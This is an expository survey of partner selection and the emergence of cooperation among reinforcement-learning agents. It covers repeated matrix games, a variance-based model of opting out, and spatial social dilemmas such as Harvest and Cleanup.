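# Partner selection and cooperation in Markov games: from repeated matrix games to spatial social dilemmas

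## Social dilemmas, Markov games and the problem of carrying partner selection over

Partner selection is any mechanism by which an agent's own choices affect whom it interacts with. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn at once by trial and error from numerical rewards, study it as a route to cooperation in social dilemmas. In these situations, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. Partner selection is appealing because designers don't have to build concern for others into the agents. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained agents only on their own scores in a repeated dilemma. Most encounters eventually ended in mutual cooperation when the agents could pick their partners, but agents paired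 at random learned to defect.

That experiment used a matrix game, in which players choose simultaneously once per round and a table gives the payoffs. Most of the positive results since then also come from matrix games. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), for example, adds agents with moral rewards but keeps the same repeated game. Outside the laboratory, cooperation is seldom a single move labelled "cooperate". *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) mentions maintaining irrigation systems and sharing a fishery, where people cooperate through many actions over time and those actions change the environment. Markov games can represent such cases, but a selection mechanism designed around a payoff table needs substantial changes to work in them.

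### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

The standard matrix dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Four letters denote the possible payoffs to one player. The payoffs below, for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the related Stag Hunt, come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Anastassacos and colleagues used the same Prisoner's Dilemma.

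| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| R (reward): both cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| S (sucker's payoff): cooperates while the partner defects | 0 | 0 |
| T (temptation): defects while the partner cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| P (punishment): both defect | 1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R > P > S (here 4 > 3 > 1 > 0). Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is better by one point whatever the partner does. Yet if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A further condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that steady cooperation earns more than taking turns exploiting each other, which here would average 2 points per player per round.

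The Stag Hunt differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in that mutual cooperation earns more than exploiting a cooperator. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperation earns 4p and defection earns 2p + 1, so a player should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to do so. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own move, whereas mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues call the motive to defect greed when T > R and fear when P > S. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, while the Stag Hunt has only fear.

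Sustaining cooperation through partner selection is harder in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, finding a reliable partner is enough, because an agent then does best by cooperating. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can earn an extra point by defecting against a reliable partner. Selection can sustain cooperation there only if the defector later loses that gain, either because it loses partners or because others retaliate. Cooperation in a game whose payoffs turn out to resemble a Stag Hunt is therefore much weaker evidence that partner selection can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

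### From a payoff table to a Markov game

In a Markov game, the agents' joint actions determine both their rewards and the next state. Hughes and colleagues use a version with five components, in which each of N agents sees only part of the state. Script letters distinguish the states and transitions from the payoffs S and T.

- 𝒮 is the set of states. A state describes everything at one moment: where each agent stands, which way it faces, which squares hold an apple.
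- 𝒜ⁱ is the set of actions open to agent i. In the games of Hughes and colleagues there are eight to ten of them, for moving, turning and firing a beam.
- 𝒯 is the transition function. It takes the current state and the actions of all the agents together, and returns a probability for each possible next state.
- rⁱ is agent i's reward function. It takes the same inputs and returns a number, so one agent's reward can depend on what all the others do.
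- O is the observation function, which turns the full state into agent i's own view, oⁱ. In these games the view is a window of 15 by 15 squares around the agent, with three colour values per square.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones.

A matrix game is the smallest case of a Markov game. 𝒮 contains a single state that both players see in full, and each player can only "cooperate" or "defect". The transition function always returns to that state, and the reward function is the payoff table. A repeated matrix game whose players can look up each other's past moves has slightly more structure, since the record of moves is a kind of state, but nothing else carries over from one round to the next.

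Leibo and colleagues introduced the term sequential social dilemma for a Markov game in which whole policies, not single actions, count as cooperation or defection, and the long-run payoffs of those policies satisfy inequalities like those above. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes the dilemma in terms of outcomes. The policies that are best for each agent individually leave everyone with less than a cooperative arrangement would, but a single defector could exploit that arrangement. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given map has this property. The Markov games that follow are also spatial games, in which agents move about a shared map and usually see only part of it.

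### How independent agents learn

An agent's policy, written πⁱ(aⁱ | oⁱ), is its rule for choosing actions: for each observation it gives a probability to each action. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted, and learning means looking for a policy that makes the expected return large:

Vⁱ(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rⁱ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, sₜ and aₜ are the state and the joint action at step t, and E is the average over all randomness in the game and the policies. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight a reward loses with each step of delay. Both Leibo and colleagues and Anastassacos and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full weight. The two studies use different kinds of step, however. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma a step is an entire encounter, so a hundred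 steps make a long history, while on a grid a step is only a move of one square or a quarter turn. On a grid, a benefit that arrives a few hundred steps after the act that caused it therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, even though the episode is still running.

Both studies trained their agents by Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a on seeing o. After each step it corrects the estimate:

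Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

The bracket is the difference between the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action at the next observation o′, and what the agent had expected. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. Hughes and colleagues instead used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly and makes an action more probable when it has led to more reward than expected.

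In all three studies, each agent learns independently from its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that this is sound if the other agents keep their policies fixed, because the learner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, but not if they are learning too. Suppose an agent has found that partners with a cooperative record are easy to exploit, so that defecting against them earns 4. If those partners then learn to retaliate, defecting against a partner with the same record earns 1. The agent's observation is the same, but its estimate of what defecting earns is now wrong. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) counts this problem, called non-stationarity, among the main difficulties of the field. Anastassacos and colleagues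 dealt with it by discarding each agent's stored experience after every episode, so that the agents trained only on how the others currently behaved. Leibo and colleagues accept it as part of what they want to study, since people also learn while others around them are learning.

Behaviour is cooperative if it raises others' returns in a dilemma, whatever reward produced it. A prosocial reward is a training signal that favours good outcomes for others or conduct that benefits them. The agents of Anastassacos and colleagues learned to cooperate without receiving a prosocial reward.

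### Harvest and Cleanup

Two spatial games serve as standard tests. In both, an agent's only positive reward is 1 for each apple it collects.

In Harvest (called Commons Harvest in later versions), apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Under the 2018 rules of Hughes and colleagues, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more apples within a distance of two, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. If nothing nearby changes, an apple in a dense patch returns after 20 steps on average. With only one apple nearby, it takes an average of 200 steps, a fifth of the 1,000-step episode, and a patch with no apples left never recovers. Each agent has an incentive to eat quickly before the others do, but if all of them do so, the food runs out.

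Apples regrow two to five times more slowly in the version from Melting Pot, a widely used suite of multi-agent test games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) gives regrowth chances of 0.025, 0.005 and 0.001 for the same three cases, so the average wait beside a single remaining apple is 1,000 steps. Results from one version may not hold in the other.

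In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but only if a river some distance away (Hughes and colleagues call it an aquifer) is clean enough. At each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up. Once waste covers 40% of the river, apples stop growing. Hughes and colleagues start every episode with the river just past that point, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning itself brings no reward. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the cleaning action also reaches only a short distance, so a cleaner has to leave the field while the others stay and eat.

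Hughes and colleagues class Cleanup as a public goods dilemma, in which an individual must make a sacrifice to provide a resource that all share, and Harvest as a commons dilemma, in which an individual is tempted to use up such a resource. Cooperation therefore requires an agent to act in Cleanup and to hold back in Harvest.

### What a matrix game supplies and a spatial game does not

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma already has four features that Harvest and Cleanup lack: actions labelled "cooperate" and "defect", a bounded encounter, an identified partner whom others can exclude, and a one-symbol record of past conduct. Anastassacos and colleagues therefore needed to add very little to implement partner selection.

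A matrix game labels each move as cooperation or defection, but in a Markov game such as Harvest, researchers have to design a way to measure cooperation. Agents in Harvest can step, turn, fire a beam or stand still, and the same step onto an apple is harmless in a full patch but ruinous when the apple is the last one. In *Beyond the Matrix*, Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) point out that cooperation may result from a whole sequence of actions, with no single moment that separates it from defection. It may also take several forms. In Cleanup, they suggest, agents might take turns at the river, or each might look after its own stretch of water and eat only nearby apples. Leibo and colleagues add that cooperativeness is a matter of degree. To classify policies, they had to choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam at a rival, and set two thresholds. Policies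 below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither class.

Encounters in Markov games also lack a clear start and end. In the matrix experiment, one agent chose another, the two played a single round, and both received their payoffs immediately. In Harvest, five agents share a map for 1,000 steps, and an agent that strips a patch harms whoever would have eaten there later, so it is hard to say which pair was playing or when they stopped. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of many of these games, includes a Prisoner's Dilemma arena with clearly defined encounters. Four agents walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens until one hits another with a beam. The hit starts and ends the encounter, and a payoff table is applied to the mix of tokens that each agent holds.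 An agent with three cooperate tokens and one defect token that meets a pure cooperator earns 3.5, while its partner earns 2. The arena makes encounters clear and still allows degrees of cooperation, but its tokens only represent conduct that would be actual work in Cleanup.

Exclusion is even harder to carry over to spatial games. Anastassacos and colleagues let each agent choose a specific partner from all the others, and an agent that nobody chose missed chances to score. In Cleanup, clean water is a public good because the apples grow for everyone, including agents that never went near the river. An agent may also be unable to tell the others apart. The two-player games of Leibo and colleagues show each agent itself in blue and its opponent in red, which would not distinguish the opponents in a five-player game. Spatial games do allow physical exclusion. Guo and colleagues describe a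 version of Harvest with single-entrance rooms, where an agent can guard the apples by hitting intruders with a beam that sends them back to a starting point, and another version with two entrances, which takes two defenders. But guarding a room controls access to a resource, which is closer to territory or punishment than to choosing a partner, and an agent may well guard its apples against cooperators and defectors alike.

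The record of past conduct was the easiest part of the matrix experiment to provide. Each agent saw the last move of every other agent, coded as two digits, so in a population of 20 it looked at 38 numbers when choosing a partner. This record was complete, accurate and the same for every agent. On a map, past conduct consists of several hundred small movements, most of them outside any given observer's window. An agent picking apples in the field may never see who cleaned the river. In Harvest there is even less to see, because an agent shows restraint by leaving an apple where it was. An agent must therefore either piece together a record from what it has seen or receive one that the experimenter has computed from the full state of the game. In the second case, it chooses partners using knowledge it could not have gained by playing.

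## How partner selection produces cooperation in repeated matrix games

Partner selection can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if an agent's present conduct affects which partners it has later, or how they treat it. Researchers have created this connection in two ways. Some let agents pick a partner from the whole population, while others only let agents opt out, leaving their current partner for a random replacement.

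### Choosing from the whole population

Each round of the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues has two phases. In the selection phase, every agent picks a partner based on the others' last moves. In the play phase, the two agents see each other's last move and play the dilemma once. The other agents see these new moves when they next choose partners.

Picking a partner earns no reward, so an agent can judge its choice only by what it earns in the game that follows. Each agent has two small neural networks, one that learns whom to pick and one that learns how to play. Because the networks are separate, they can explore at different rates. Agents pick a partner at random 10% of the time and a move at random 5% of the time. Half of the random moves are defections, so an agent that has learned to always cooperate still defects in about 2.5% of its games.

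An agent cannot refuse to play when another picks it, so exclusion is only partial. However badly an agent has behaved, it still starts one game per round, and it can pick the most cooperative agent in the population as its partner. It loses only the games that others would have started with it, which come to one per round for the average agent. A cooperator picked by a known defector can protect itself only by defecting too.

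Because agents see just one past move, the playing network can learn only four strategies:

- ALL C always cooperates.
- ALL D always defects.
- Tit-for-Tat copies the partner's last move.
- Reverse Tit-for-Tat does the opposite of the partner's last move.

A Tit-for-Tat player normally copies what its partner last did to it. In this experiment, it copies the partner's last move even if that move was against another agent, so an agent that exploits one cooperator can expect retaliation from the next Tit-for-Tat player it meets.

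If every possible partner plays Tit-for-Tat, an agent earns the most by always cooperating. It then earns 3 per game, compared with 1 if it always defects. An agent that alternates averages 2, because it earns 4 when it defects against a partner who has seen it cooperate, then 0 when it cooperates with a partner who has seen it defect. This incentive to cooperate is missing while nearly everyone defects, so the hard part is reaching a population with enough Tit-for-Tat players.

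### Four phases of learning

In the average over 14 runs, the population went through four phases. For roughly the first 2,500 episodes, the agents learned to defect because they had not yet learned to pick partners well. When partner choices are close to random, a good record brings no future benefit.

From about episode 2,500, agents became better at finding partners who had just cooperated, and used this skill to exploit them. Mutual defection fell steeply and exploitation rose. This phase made the later ones possible because defectors and cooperators both benefit from a cooperative partner, with whom a defector can earn 4 and a cooperator 3. The whole population therefore learned to look for cooperators out of pure self-interest, and the few cooperators could begin to find each other.

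The third phase started at about episode 5,000, when exploitation dropped sharply as more agents learned to retaliate. Mutual cooperation was rising steadily by episode 7,500, and by episode 10,000 it had overtaken exploitation as the most common outcome. By then, 90% of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their last game. After about 15,000 episodes, the population entered a fourth, mostly stable phase, in which a large majority of encounters ended in mutual cooperation and Tit-for-Tat was the most common strategy.

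The randomly paired agents never got beyond the first phase, and two agents that played only each other also ended up defecting every time. Neither repetition nor a large population was enough to produce cooperation among these learners.

Whether partner selection produced cooperation also depended on how much the agents explored. With more exploration, the population moved through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. A random cooperative move may reveal a better strategy when everyone defects, but a random defection in a cooperative population only lowers someone's payoff. With too little exploration, the agents failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

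### Why unconditional cooperators earn more than their protectors

In the third phase, agents that always cooperated (ALL C) earned the most, although most agents were adopting Tit-for-Tat. This is because agents see only each other's last move, so they can't tell why another agent defected. When a Tit-for-Tat player punishes a defector, it is itself recorded as having defected. In the next round, other agents are less likely to pick it, and any Tit-for-Tat player it meets will defect against it. ALL C players avoid this because they never punish anyone.

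ALL C players also benefit from the punishment that Tit-for-Tat players carry out. A defector cannot tell an ALL C player from a Tit-for-Tat player that has just cooperated, so as Tit-for-Tat spreads, more of the defector's attempts to exploit a partner end in mutual defection. This punishment is a kind of public good to which ALL C players do not contribute. If too many agents switched to ALL C, defecting would become advantageous again.

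Anastassacos and colleagues find it surprising that selfish learners keep punishing even though ALL C earns more, and they don't settle why. One likely reason is that an agent benefits from punishing immediately, while the harm to its reputation is hard to trace. Against a partner that is about to defect, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The lost reputation hurts the agent only in later games, and the agent sees other agents' records but not its own. Punishing would presumably harm an agent's reputation less if others could tell it from an unprovoked defection, but they would need to see more than the single move they see here.

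### Learning when to leave

Few real settings let agents pick any partner from a full list. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested a much weaker form of partner selection. Their 20 agents start in random pairs. Before each of the 20 rounds in an episode, each agent sees its partner's last move and decides whether to stay or leave. If either agent leaves, both go into a pool, and the program pairs everyone in it at random. Agents cannot request a particular partner, and if the pool contains only two agents, they are paired with each other again.

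Earlier studies of this game produced cooperation by imposing a rule called Out-for-Tat, under which an agent leaves a partner that defected and stays with one that cooperated. If both partners follow the rule, a pair stays together only when both cooperated. Leung and Turrini instead used Q-learning to let each agent learn both when to leave and how to play. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Exploiting a cooperator therefore earned 2 points more than mutual cooperation, compared with only 1 point more in the experiment with free choice of partner.

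Over 20 simulations, the agents again started by learning to defect during the first 500 episodes. By episode 3,000, they had learned to stay with a partner, or at least with a cooperative one. Cooperation spread between episodes 3,000 and 20,000, and by the end of that period mutual cooperation was overtaking mutual defection. By episode 100,000, nearly 80% of agents were cooperating, and in runs twice as long the figure levelled off at around 85%. Populations of 40 and 60 agents gave nearly the same results. With random matching in every round, defection quickly took over.

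In both experiments, the agents learned whom to keep or pick before they learned to cooperate. Leung and Turrini argue that Out-for-Tat is easier to learn because a cooperative partner is worth keeping whether the agent plans to cooperate with it or exploit it, and leaving a defector does the agent no harm. Tit-for-Tat is harder because punishing a partner can also hurt the punisher. Once Out-for-Tat is common, cooperators leave defectors quickly and stay together when they meet. Two agents that cooperate with each other for a whole episode earn 60 points each, compared with 20 each for two that defect throughout.

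Leaving accounted for only some of the cooperation. At the end of training, nearly half of the agents combined Out-for-Tat with either Tit-for-Tat or unconditional cooperation, but many others had learned to stay whatever their partner did. An agent that always stays and plays Tit-for-Tat is using ordinary retaliation within a lasting relationship. Random matching removes both lasting relationships and the choice to leave, so a comparison with it can't show how much each contributes. A population in permanent pairs would have been a useful control.

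For comparison, Leung and Turrini made every agent follow Out-for-Tat. More than 80% of agents ended up cooperating, about as many as when agents learned the rule, but mutual defection declined faster and levelled off sooner. Learning the rule seems to delay cooperation more than it reduces its final level.

Defectors can opt out too, and in Leung and Turrini's late populations they made most of the decisions to leave. *Repeated Games with Partner Choice* describes two opposing effects of this option in evolutionary simulations, where successful strategies spread through a population. The option to leave weakens punishment, because cheaters can walk away from it, but it also lets cooperators get away from cheaters. Cooperation was substantially higher with the option than without it.

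However, their defectors could not completely escape retaliation by leaving. In the published algorithm, an agent sees its new partner's last move, even if that move was against someone else, so a Tit-for-Tat player immediately defects against a defector that has just left another partner. The paper also remarks that an agent leaving a defector takes revenge on its next partner, which doesn't fit the algorithm. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) found that agents without information about a new partner's last move learn to stay unconditionally in their initial interactions and adopt rules like Out-for-Tat only in later rounds.

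### How much the population must vary

The two experiments mix partner selection with retaliation, so it is hard to tell what selection does alone. A policy-gradient model from 2026 isolates the effect of selection. Each agent cooperates with its own probability x in every round, regardless of what its partner has done. This rules out Tit-for-Tat, so any incentive to cooperate must come from partner selection.

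An agent receives b if its partner cooperates and keeps c if it defects itself, where b is larger than c. Mutual cooperation gives each agent b, and mutual defection gives each c. If only one agent defects, it gets b + c and its partner gets 0. Setting b = 3 and c = 1 gives the payoffs of Anastassacos and colleagues. The model imposes Out-for-Tat, so a pair stays together only if both agents cooperated. Otherwise, each agent gets a new partner at random from the whole population.

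In an episode of two rounds, a partner cooperates with probability y, which averages μ over the population. The agent's partner in round 1 therefore cooperates with average probability μ, whatever the agent does. If the agent defects, the pair breaks up, and the agent's partner in round 2 again cooperates with average probability μ.

If the agent cooperates in round 1, two things can happen. With probability y the partner cooperates as well, the pair stays together, and that same partner cooperates in round 2 with probability y. With probability 1 − y the pair breaks up, and the replacement cooperates with average probability μ. The average chance of facing a cooperator in round 2 is therefore

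E[ y × y + (1 − y) × μ ] = E[y²] + μ − μ² = μ + Var

where Var = E[y²] − μ² is the variance of cooperation rates in the population. By cooperating in round 1, the agent raises its chance of having a cooperating partner in round 2 by exactly Var, which is worth b × Var. Cooperating in both rounds costs 2c. An agent that always cooperates thus earns more than one that always defects by

gain = b × Var − 2c

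The variance appears because mutual cooperation can filter partners only if agents cooperate at different rates. A partner that has just cooperated is then more likely than average to cooperate often, so it is worth keeping. If all agents cooperate at the same rate, a new partner is just as good as the old one, and there is no reason to give up c to keep the old one.

In a population where half the agents cooperate with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9, the average is 0.5 and every agent differs from it by 0.4, so Var = 0.4² = 0.16. An agent that cooperates in round 1 keeps its partner half the time, and a partner it keeps has a 90% chance of being a frequent cooperator. This raises its chance of facing cooperation in round 2 from 0.50 to 0.66. With c = 1 and b = 20, the gain from cooperating is 3.2 − 2 = +1.2. With b = 10, it is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, and the agents learn to defect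 even under Out-for-Tat.

The variance of x across agents is at most 1/4, which occurs when half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. The gain in a two-round episode can therefore be positive only if b/4 > 2c, or b > 8c. The cost term is 2c because the agent uses the same x in both rounds and so incurs the cost c twice. Counting only the cost in round 1 would give b > 4c, which is too weak. With b = 6 and c = 1, for example, b exceeds 4c, but the gain is at most 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

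The same analysis covers three other rules. If pairs always stay together or always split up, an agent's conduct doesn't affect whom it meets next, so the gain is −2c and defection takes over. Reversing Out-for-Tat, so that a pair stays together only if both defected, gives the same gain as Out-for-Tat. Cooperators never keep a partner under this reversed rule, but two defectors stay together until one of them cooperates. The gain depends on whether cooperating makes an agent more likely to face a cooperator next, either because it keeps good partners or because it gets away from bad ones.

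### Longer episodes and the limits of cooperation

In a longer episode, a good partner goes on paying for several rounds. For an episode of H rounds, the model guarantees that the incentive to cooperate is at least

(H − 1)(b × Var − c) − c

which for H = 2 is the formula above. In the population with rates of 0.1 and 0.9, b = 10 was too low for two rounds. Over three rounds, an agent that always cooperates faces cooperation with probability 0.50, then 0.66, then 0.74. It earns 19 points in total, while one that always defects earns 15 from its partners' cooperation and saves 3 in costs, for a total of 18. One extra round turns a loss of 0.4 into a gain of 1.

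In long enough episodes, the guaranteed incentive is positive whenever b × Var exceeds c, so b > 4c is sufficient in the most varied population. Cooperating may also earn more than defecting at lower values of b, because the guarantee leaves out some of the later benefits. With the payoffs of Anastassacos and colleagues, b is 3c, and no population varies enough for cooperating to earn more over two rounds. But if half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, a cooperator that meets another cooperator keeps that partner for the rest of the episode, and cooperating earns slightly more than defecting once an episode lasts six rounds (15.05 points against 15).

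Even when agents benefit from cooperating, the population doesn't become purely cooperative. As agents learn to cooperate more, they become more alike, which reduces the variance that gave them the incentive to cooperate. In the two-round game, learning stops on average when b × Var has fallen to 2c, which happens at a variance of 0.1 in the example with b = 20. Each agent in the model learns at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x)², so the group that began at 0.1 ends near 0.31 and the group that began at 0.9 ends near 0.95. Average cooperation rises only from 0.50 to about 0.63.

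In this model, newly matched agents know nothing about each other, so a population of pure cooperators would be easy to exploit. Losing a partner punishes a defector only if the replacement is likely to be worse, and in this population a single defector could exploit its partner, lose it, and meet another cooperator in the next round.

Learning from individual episodes is also noisy, and the noise changes the outcome. In 30 simulations with 1,000 agents each, Out-for-Tat and its reverse split the population into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors, while always staying and always switching both led to defection. These simulations used two rounds with b = 3 and c = 0.1, for which the formula requires a variance above 0.067. The agents' starting rates had a variance of only 0.05, so noise in learning evidently made up the difference. In other simulations, where all agents started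 at x = 0.5, a higher learning rate pushed them apart and allowed a cooperative cluster to form. This may also explain how initially similar agents, like those in the two experiments, can begin to cooperate.

Noise doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. A population in the model can reach more than one long-run outcome, depending on where it starts. The cluster of defectors may persist partly because agents that almost never cooperate learn very slowly what cooperation would earn them.

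### Cooperation without partner selection

Selfish learners can cooperate even when they cannot choose or leave their partners, despite what the random-matching controls might suggest. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) show this in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, where every agent plays an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with every other agent. An agent's strategy consists of its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and its probability of cooperating after its partner defected. Each agent repeatedly adjusts both probabilities in the direction that would most quickly raise its average payoff.

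The population of 2,500 agents ended in unconditional defection when all of them learned at the same rate, but in generous Tit-for-Tat when their learning rates varied around the same average. Generous Tit-for-Tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. In both cases the agents first stopped forgiving defections almost entirely, and the outcome then depended on how many still returned cooperation. Cooperating more raises an agent's payoff if its partner's probability of cooperating is higher after cooperation than after defection by more than c/b, which was 1/2 in the main simulations. When learning rates varied, the slow learners kept enough of their initial willingness to reciprocate to push the population past that threshold.

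McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin found that selfish learners who do badly in stable pairs can reach the best possible payoffs through brief encounters in a large population. They describe this as flexibility in partner choice, but Wolfe and Plotkin say the encounters in that model are random.

These results are compatible with the random-matching controls. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents meet the same partners repeatedly and know exactly how a small change in strategy would affect their payoffs, whereas the Q-learners had to learn this by trial and error with partners that kept changing. But the results mean that cooperation among selfish learners isn't by itself evidence that partner selection caused it. Showing that requires a control with the same learners, the same variation among them and the same amount of repeated contact.

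### What each result assumes

| Assumption | Anastassacos and colleagues | Leung and Turrini | 2026 policy-gradient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over partners | Pick anyone, who cannot refuse | Stay or leave, with a random replacement | The model imposes the rule, with a random replacement |
| Information used to select | Last move of every other agent | Last move of the current partner | Both partners' moves in the round just played |
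| Possible strategies in play | Fixed move or response to one past move | Fixed move or response to one past move | One probability of cooperating |
| Main source of variation | Constant random exploration | Exploration that declines as one action looks better | Initial differences and noise in learning |

How agents explore matters especially for opting out. Leung and Turrini's agents act less randomly as the difference between the estimated values of two actions grows, so a pair that does well together rarely breaks up by accident. Leung and Turrini warn that cooperation may not survive a constant rate of random choices. Suppose both partners want to stay but each decides at random 10% of the time, as agents did when picking partners in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment. Each would then leave by accident 5% of the time, and only about one pair in seven would last through all 20 rounds.

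The policy-gradient model simplifies by drawing replacement partners from the whole population, which probably understates the incentive to cooperate. If all pairs split up and re-form at the same time, as in Leung and Turrini's game, the agents looking for partners are mostly those whose last encounter involved a defection. Replacements are then worse than average, so an agent loses more when a good partner leaves.

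All three studies also let agents change partners without penalty and play again in the very next round. If finding a new partner took several rounds, leaving a defector would carry a penalty, and the reason Out-for-Tat is so easy to learn would disappear.

Finally, every encounter involves exactly two agents, so a cooperator can retaliate against a defector or leave it without affecting anyone else. *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* points out that learning agents' success with partner selection in two-player games does not extend directly to games on networks, where a cooperator may have many defecting neighbours at once and mass defection quickly takes over.

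## Checking that a spatial game is a dilemma and scoring cooperation in it

Before researchers can study partner selection on a map such as Harvest or Cleanup, they have to show that selfish behaviour there benefits the individual and harms the group. They then need a way to score each agent's conduct, to replace the "last move" that agents check in the matrix experiments.

### Estimating a payoff table from play

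Leibo and colleagues recover a payoff table from a two-player Markov game by letting trained policies play each other. They start with one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting. They draw policies from these sets, match them for an episode, and repeat this until the average returns settle. If V(π, π′) is the expected return of an agent with policy π whose partner has policy π′, the four payoffs are

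R = V(π_C, π_C), S = V(π_C, π_D), T = V(π_D, π_C), P = V(π_D, π_D)

where π_C is a cooperative policy and π_D a defecting one. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and agents have a motive to defect out of greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

Leibo and colleagues tried this on two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Each apple grows back after a set number of steps, which the experimenters vary to make apples scarce or plentiful. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits take the other agent off the map for a while. A hit earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. They therefore measured defection by how often an agent fired while both agents were on the map. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted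 longer.

The policies from the plentiful, low-conflict settings then served as cooperators, and those from the scarce, high-conflict settings as defectors. Most versions of Gathering that qualified as dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed arises because an agent that removes its rival gets all the apples. Fear arises because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the food, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

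A weakness of this sorting is that the two sets of policies learned in different environments, so they differ in more than aggression. A policy trained where apples were plentiful has had little practice at finding scarce apples or dodging a rival that shoots well. If it earns little against an aggressive partner, its low S may partly reflect inexperience rather than restraint.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Depending on the radius and the size of the bonus, the estimated tables included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and Chicken, which gives agents a motive of greed but not of fear. The same map can therefore contain a hard dilemma or an easy one, so a cooperative result from Wolfpack would be hard to interpret unless someone had estimated the table for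 the exact settings used.

### When learning is the obstacle

Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. They attribute this to defection being harder to learn in Gathering and cooperation being harder to learn in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it needs to learn to aim before it can profit from defecting. In Wolfpack, an agent can ignore the other wolf when hunting alone, but has to coordinate with it to cooperate. A payoff table doesn't show this difference, since both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma.

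The result also means that a low or high score may reflect only what an agent failed to learn. An agent with a small network may look peaceful in Gathering because it never learned to shoot, or selfish in Wolfpack because it never learned to hunt with others. Its score would then change with more capacity or training even if its rewards stayed the same.

Longer horizons favour cooperation in the repeated matrix games, but in both of these spatial games, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this happens because an agent benefits from removing a rival only afterwards, when it can collect apples without interference. A higher discount factor therefore makes defection more attractive.

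### The Schelling diagram

A full payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two agents. Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram instead, which shows what one agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting, for each possible number of cooperators among the others. Let C(k) be the return to a cooperator and D(k) the return to a defector when k of the other N − 1 agents cooperate. Hughes and colleagues count cooperators slightly differently in different parts of their definition, but counted this way throughout, their conditions are:

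- Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect: C(N − 1) > D(0).
- A cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors: C(N − 1) > C(0).
- Defecting pays more when few others cooperate (fear: D(k) > C(k) for small k), when many others do (greed: D(k) > C(k) for large k), or both.

With two agents, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are R, S, T and P. The following table gives invented returns for a four-agent game.

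| Other agents who cooperate | Return to a cooperator, C(k) | Return to a defector, D(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 18 | 24 |
| 3 | 24 | 30 |

If all four agents cooperate, they earn 24 each, and if all defect, they earn 4 each. A lone cooperator earns 2. Defecting earns more in every row, so both fear and greed are present and the game is a social dilemma. An agent with three cooperators gains 6 by defecting, but the other three each drop from 24 to 18, so the group loses 12.

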